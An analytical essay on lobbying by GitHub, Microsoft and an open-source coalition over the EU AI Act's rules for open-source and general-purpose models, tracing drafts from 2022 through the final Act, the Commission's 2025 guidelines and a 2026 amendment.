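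Large software companies also used open-source developers as an argument. On 27 September 2022, BSA (2022), a trade association that Schyns says Microsoft created in 1988, published a statement with other industry groups against including general-purpose AI in the Act. They argued partly that this would "severely impact open-source development in Europe". In a passage quoted in Open Future's *BSA publishes open letter on GPAI* (2022), the groups claimed that the French draft would bind open-source developers at every phase of development, whatever the risk. This was an exaggeration, because the draft exempted providers who excluded high-risk uses in good faith. GitHub published its position paper about three weeks later.

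Not all small companies welcomed this help. Sebastiano Toffaletti, secretary general of the European Digital SME Alliance, told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some of its members to sign the BSA letter. The alliance advised them not to. If the Act left out general-purpose AI, the small firms that built products on it would have to do the compliance work. The alliance also complained publicly about the lobbying to exclude such systems in *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*. BSA replied that developers of every size would face heavy and sometimes impossible requirements.

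Microsoft and GitHub agreed on the basic principle. About six months after the proposal, Microsoft gave the example of a restaurant that uses the same text-analysis service to read customer reviews and to shortlist job applicants. The supplier often cannot see how the service is being used, so Microsoft wanted a separate legal role for the "deployer" and more accountability for whoever was closest to the people affected. It also wanted to move recital 60's reference to technology suppliers into the body of the Act. GitHub built on the same recital a year later. It also asked to delete the paragraph on pre-trained models. That request began "If Title IA remains", referring to the Council's section on general-purpose AI, which suggests that GitHub, like Microsoft, would have preferred no such section.

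Microsoft's argument covered any supplier of a general-purpose tool, including one that charged for it. GitHub's open-source exemption was narrower, although some of GitHub's other amendments would also have helped suppliers that charged.

Microsoft's position changed during 2023. In March, it was still asking the Commission to focus regulation on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). By the end of June, its president, Brad Smith, had accepted duties on the most capable models themselves. In *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (2023), he wanted these duties "calibrated to model-level risk". Eighteen days later, GitHub's McKinley asked for rules "calibrated to model risk level". The similar wording could be a coincidence.

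Smith went on to say that he wanted an international code to include licensing for highly capable models, and he recommended that companies check who their customers are, as banks do. These proposals would have suited open-source developers badly, partly because somebody who puts a model on a public website cannot know who downloads it. Smith's post does not mention open source, while McKinley questioned how open-source developers, academics and non-profits could comply with obligations designed for products.

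Dohmke's speech mentioned Copilot but not Microsoft. As worded, the exemption GitHub proposed would have left Microsoft's paid AI services subject to the Act, which is GitHub's best defence against the charge that it was serving its parent company. That charge has continued since the negotiations ended. Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, accused GitHub of misrepresenting how open-source licences work in order to oppose changes to a Californian law on AI transparency. He added that the AI systems in question were not open source.

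## How did GitHub respond to Parliament's rules for foundation models, and what became law?

By spring 2023, Parliament's negotiators had drafted an open-source exemption that gave GitHub much of what it had requested the previous October but did not cover the most widely useful models. A footnote in Open Future's April coalition letter, *AI Act open source exemption*, gives the draft's wording as of 23 March.

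The draft grouped openly licensed software, models and data as "AI components". The Act would not apply to them unless a provider supplied them as part of a system that was high-risk, banned or subject to transparency duties, such as a chatbot that must tell people they are talking to a machine. Under an accompanying recital, putting a component in an open repository would not count as placing it on the market. Another clause exempted component developers from any duty to help companies that used their components. GitHub had asked for something close to each of these provisions.

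The last sentence of the exemption excluded "fundamental general purpose AI models", which were subject to separate requirements under a new Article 28b. The exemption would cover a student who published a small program for sorting emails, but not a volunteer group that published a large language model.

### The coalition letter

The signatories were GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, LAION, OpenForum Europe, Wikimedia, Creative Commons and Open Future. EleutherAI and LAION are non-profit research groups that publish AI models and training data. The letter went to four members of Parliament: Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led the work for the two committees; Sergey Lagodinsky of the Greens; and Axel Voss, whose committee's text GitHub had adapted in October. The signatories expected a vote on 26 April, but the committees did not vote until 11 May.

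The letter asked for only the sentence on general-purpose models to be deleted. It called much of the rest "well-reasoned" and accepted that the Act should cover all commercially deployed open-source systems, as well as free ones that were high-risk, banned or subject to transparency duties. This request was far narrower than Dohmke's in February, and slightly narrower than the one in GitHub's position paper, which had not accepted the transparency duties.

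The draft did not fully secure the limit on commercial systems, however. The exemption did not mention commercial deployment. A recital explained when supplying a component might be a commercial activity, but did not say that a commercial component would lose the exemption. If Parliament had only struck the last sentence, a company could have sold a general-purpose model under an open licence and argued that Article 28b did not apply to it. The signatories said they did not want that result, so they should have asked for a replacement sentence, not just a deletion.

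GitHub and Hugging Face also had their own interest in the exemption. According to the letter, the exemption made clear to users of both sites that sharing AI components openly does not place them on the market.

### Nearly 2,500 registrations

The letter's main example was EleutherAI, which it said had released "154 models for each of 16 general purpose AI model architectures". Article 28b would have required developers to register their models in an EU database, and the letter warned of nearly 2,500 registrations (154 × 16 = 2,464) for one research project.

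The project was Pythia, a set of language models for studying how such models learn. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) describe 16 models with eight designs, ranging in size from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained each design once on a large collection of mostly English text and once on the same collection with near-duplicates removed.

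The 154 "models" are checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in its training. Biderman and colleagues saved one before training began, ten during the first 512 steps, and 143 more at intervals of 1,000 steps. Researchers can use them to find out when a model starts to memorise text or pick up a bias.

The total of 2,464 therefore includes many copies of each of the same 16 models. Sixteen of the copies had not been trained at all and another 160 had completed less than 0.5% of their training, so it would have been odd to call these general-purpose AI. A sensible regulator would probably have asked for 16 registrations, or perhaps one for the whole set.

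The example has some basis, because anyone can download and run a checkpoint, and the later ones are nearly finished models. Even the version of Article 28b that Parliament adopted in June left unclear whether each saved version needed its own entry, so a cautious lawyer might have registered them all. But the letter presented the worst possible reading as the plain consequence of the draft, and did not mention that the models were stages of the same training runs.

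Registration was also a poor choice of duty, because it mostly means filling in a form, and a program could have filled in most of the 2,464 forms. Article 28b contained much heavier duties, which would have been hard for a non-profit that published a single model.

### The text of 14 June 2023

Parliament kept the sentence denying foundation models the open-source exemption. In the European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023), it comes at the end of Article 2(5e), which contains the exemption. The text defined foundation models as AI models trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

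Article 28b applied to foundation models however they were supplied, and expressly covered those released under open-source licences. The provider had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and to examine the training data for bias. It had to test the model extensively, with independent experts involved, and write documentation for the companies that would build on it. It also had to set up a quality management system, register the model, and keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years. Providers of models that generate text or images had further duties, such as publishing a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

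The signatories lost ground on an exemption for open-source developers. In March, Article 28 had freed these developers from duties towards companies that built on their components, but by June the exemption appeared only in a recital. Article 28 now required the provider of a foundation model to supply documentation and assistance when somebody built the model directly into a high-risk system. Parliament did adopt one word GitHub had proposed in October, "commercial", so recital 60 now referred to the "commercial supply" of software and pre-trained models. But because Parliament put "in particular" before the phrase, the recital still did not exclude volunteers.

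The text was also unclear about the most common case, a model that somebody uploads for free. Providers had to comply with Article 28b before making a model available on the market or putting it into service, but recital 12b said that putting a component in an open repository counted as neither. Paul Keller pointed this out on the day of the committee vote in Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023). Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* also noted that the recitals seemed to protect open models while the binding text did not.

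A court could have reconciled the two by applying Article 28b only to open models supplied commercially. That reading would have given every clause some purpose and the coalition most of what it wanted. But recitals cannot override articles, and few volunteers would have wanted to test that reading in court.

Keller doubted that the exemption would help much even without this problem. Most useful systems are either foundation models or intended to interact with people, so he suspected that it covered little beyond components that do nothing on their own. His criticism of these limits is fair, although Open Future had itself accepted them in April and the transparency duties were light compared with those in Article 28b.

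### Why Parliament covered open models

Parliament gave its reasons for regulating foundation models in recitals 60e to 60h. Developers can reuse one model in countless other systems, so its faults can spread widely. A company that builds on a model has no control over its development and may be too weak to demand information. Parliament therefore wanted the original developer to share the responsibility. It also noted that nobody knew how these models would evolve.

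None of these recitals explains why open models should have the same duties as closed ones. The closest is a remark that providers' internal assessments should apply regardless of "distribution channels". The argument about control applies to open models, since a company that downloads one cannot change the data it was trained on. The argument about bargaining power applies less well, because a company with its own copy of a model does not depend on the supplier's continued cooperation. Recital 60f accepted this reasoning for models offered as a service, allowing the supplier to stop cooperating if it handed over the model with extensive information about its data and development. Parliament could have offered well-documented open models a similar concession in Article 28b.

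New AI releases also pushed Parliament towards broad rules. Keller pointed out that Microsoft's AI-powered Bing, GPT-4 and Google's chatbot all came out while members were working on their compromise. He also saw the limits on the exemption as a way to stop companies from using open source as a loophole.

### Could a non-profit have complied?

In her Fortune article of 17 July, a month after the vote, McKinley welcomed the exemption but questioned whether non-profits could meet duties designed for products. She did not mention that the exemption excluded foundation models, or repeat the request to delete the sentence.

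On 26 July, GitHub and five of the other signatories went further in a joint paper, EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They now accepted duties on risk assessment, data and documentation for every foundation model on the market or in service. They wanted the other duties, including quality management and registration, to apply only to models that were commercially deployed or exceeded a threshold. Keller had proposed a similar division in May.

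The joint paper also gave better reasons than the letter for doubting that a non-profit could comply. A quality management system usually requires a definite product and dedicated staff. Volunteer projects often train models on other people's computers, so they cannot measure the energy use themselves. EleutherAI was an informal group for nearly three years before it became a legal entity, and it is unclear who in such a group would have kept documents for ten years.

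Other duties look manageable. The Pythia team had already published its training data and code, tested its models on eight standard benchmarks, and studied gender bias. It repeated the last part of some models' training using text in which most pronouns were feminine, which reduced bias on a benchmark. A group that does this voluntarily can probably document its data and assess risks. McKinley's doubts were therefore justified for some of Article 28b but not all of it, and the joint paper made roughly the same distinction.

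### What became law

Negotiators agreed on the final Act in December 2023. It calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models" and regulates them separately from AI systems. It omits the sentence that the coalition had wanted to strike, but also the broad exemption for components that contained it. Article 2(12) exempts only open-source AI systems, and Article 53(2) gives open models a separate, smaller exemption.

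The table compares GitHub's main requests of October 2022 with the result.

| GitHub's request | Final Act | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Code and model files are not AI systems | Models are separate from systems, but general-purpose models have their own duties | Partly |
| Sites that host AI code are not distributors | No express exclusion; under recital 103, sharing in an open repository is not in itself "monetisation" | Partly |
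| Exempt research, including the sharing of open code and models | Article 2(6) exempts systems and models solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8) exempts work before release; neither exempts sharing in general | Partly |
| Delete the paragraph on pre-trained models | The Council's paragraph is gone, but Article 53 regulates general-purpose models directly | Mostly not |
| Exempt open-source systems unless high-risk or paid for | Article 2(12) does so, except for high-risk, banned and transparency-bound systems; recital 103 denies the benefit to paid-for components | Mostly |
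| No duty to help companies downstream | Article 25(4) agrees for open components other than general-purpose models; Article 53(2) frees most open models from supplying documentation | Mostly |

Article 53 sets four duties for providers of general-purpose models. As Linux Foundation Europe explains, those who publish a model under an open licence are exempt from two of them, keeping technical documentation and giving information to companies that build on the model. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. According to Recital 104, this is because an open licence does not necessarily reveal what data went into a model.

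To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The ordinary duties do not include registration or a quality management system, so the final Act is closer to the joint paper's proposal than to Article 28b or the letter.

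GitHub fared less well on recital 12b, in which Parliament had said that putting components in an open repository does not place them on the market. The final recital 103 says only that doing so does not amount to monetisation. A developer who uploads a model for free can therefore keep the open-source exemption, but may still be a provider.

Article 25(4) requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information the suppliers will provide. It exempts suppliers of open-source components, unless those components are general-purpose models. Article 53 does not require a researcher who publishes an open-source language model to document it for a recruitment firm, but Article 25(4) could still require her to reach an agreement with the firm if it builds the model into its hiring software. It is hard to see how she could do this with every firm that downloads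 her model.

### How the Commission reads the exemption

The Commission published guidelines on general-purpose models in July 2025. Under them, uploading a model to a public repository is one way of placing it on the market, a reading GitHub had spent years trying to prevent. The guidelines also say that a licence does not qualify as open if it forbids commercial use or requires companies with many users to get separate permission, which closes a gap in GitHub's position paper.

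But the guidelines leave out many small models. As a rough test, a model is general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, images or video. Training is commonly estimated to take six calculations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text). The largest Pythia models have 12 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so their training took roughly 2 × 10²² calculations, about a fifth of the threshold. Under this test, none of the 2,464 checkpoints mentioned in the coalition's letter would be a general-purpose model.

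Lawyers still warn developers not to rely on the exemption for AI systems. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), which the law firm updated after the guidelines appeared, calls it "surprisingly limited". That seems right, since a free chatbot or image generator usually has transparency duties whatever its licence. In June 2026, GitHub and three other companies nevertheless cited the EU's code of practice on transparency as a model for a California bill, because under it open-source developers need only notify downstream users of good documentation practices.

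The following month, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. Its main changes, including later dates for the high-risk rules and new powers for the EU's AI Office, do not seem to alter the wording of the open-source exemptions. But it also banned AI systems built to generate sexual images of children, or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban extends to systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. Because Article 2(12) does not exempt banned systems, an open-source image generator can now be illegal under this ban even if its developer never intended such use. A recital does allow for the difficulty of correcting a model after an open-source release. If people get round the safeguards, the corrective measures the developer must take depend partly on how it released the system.
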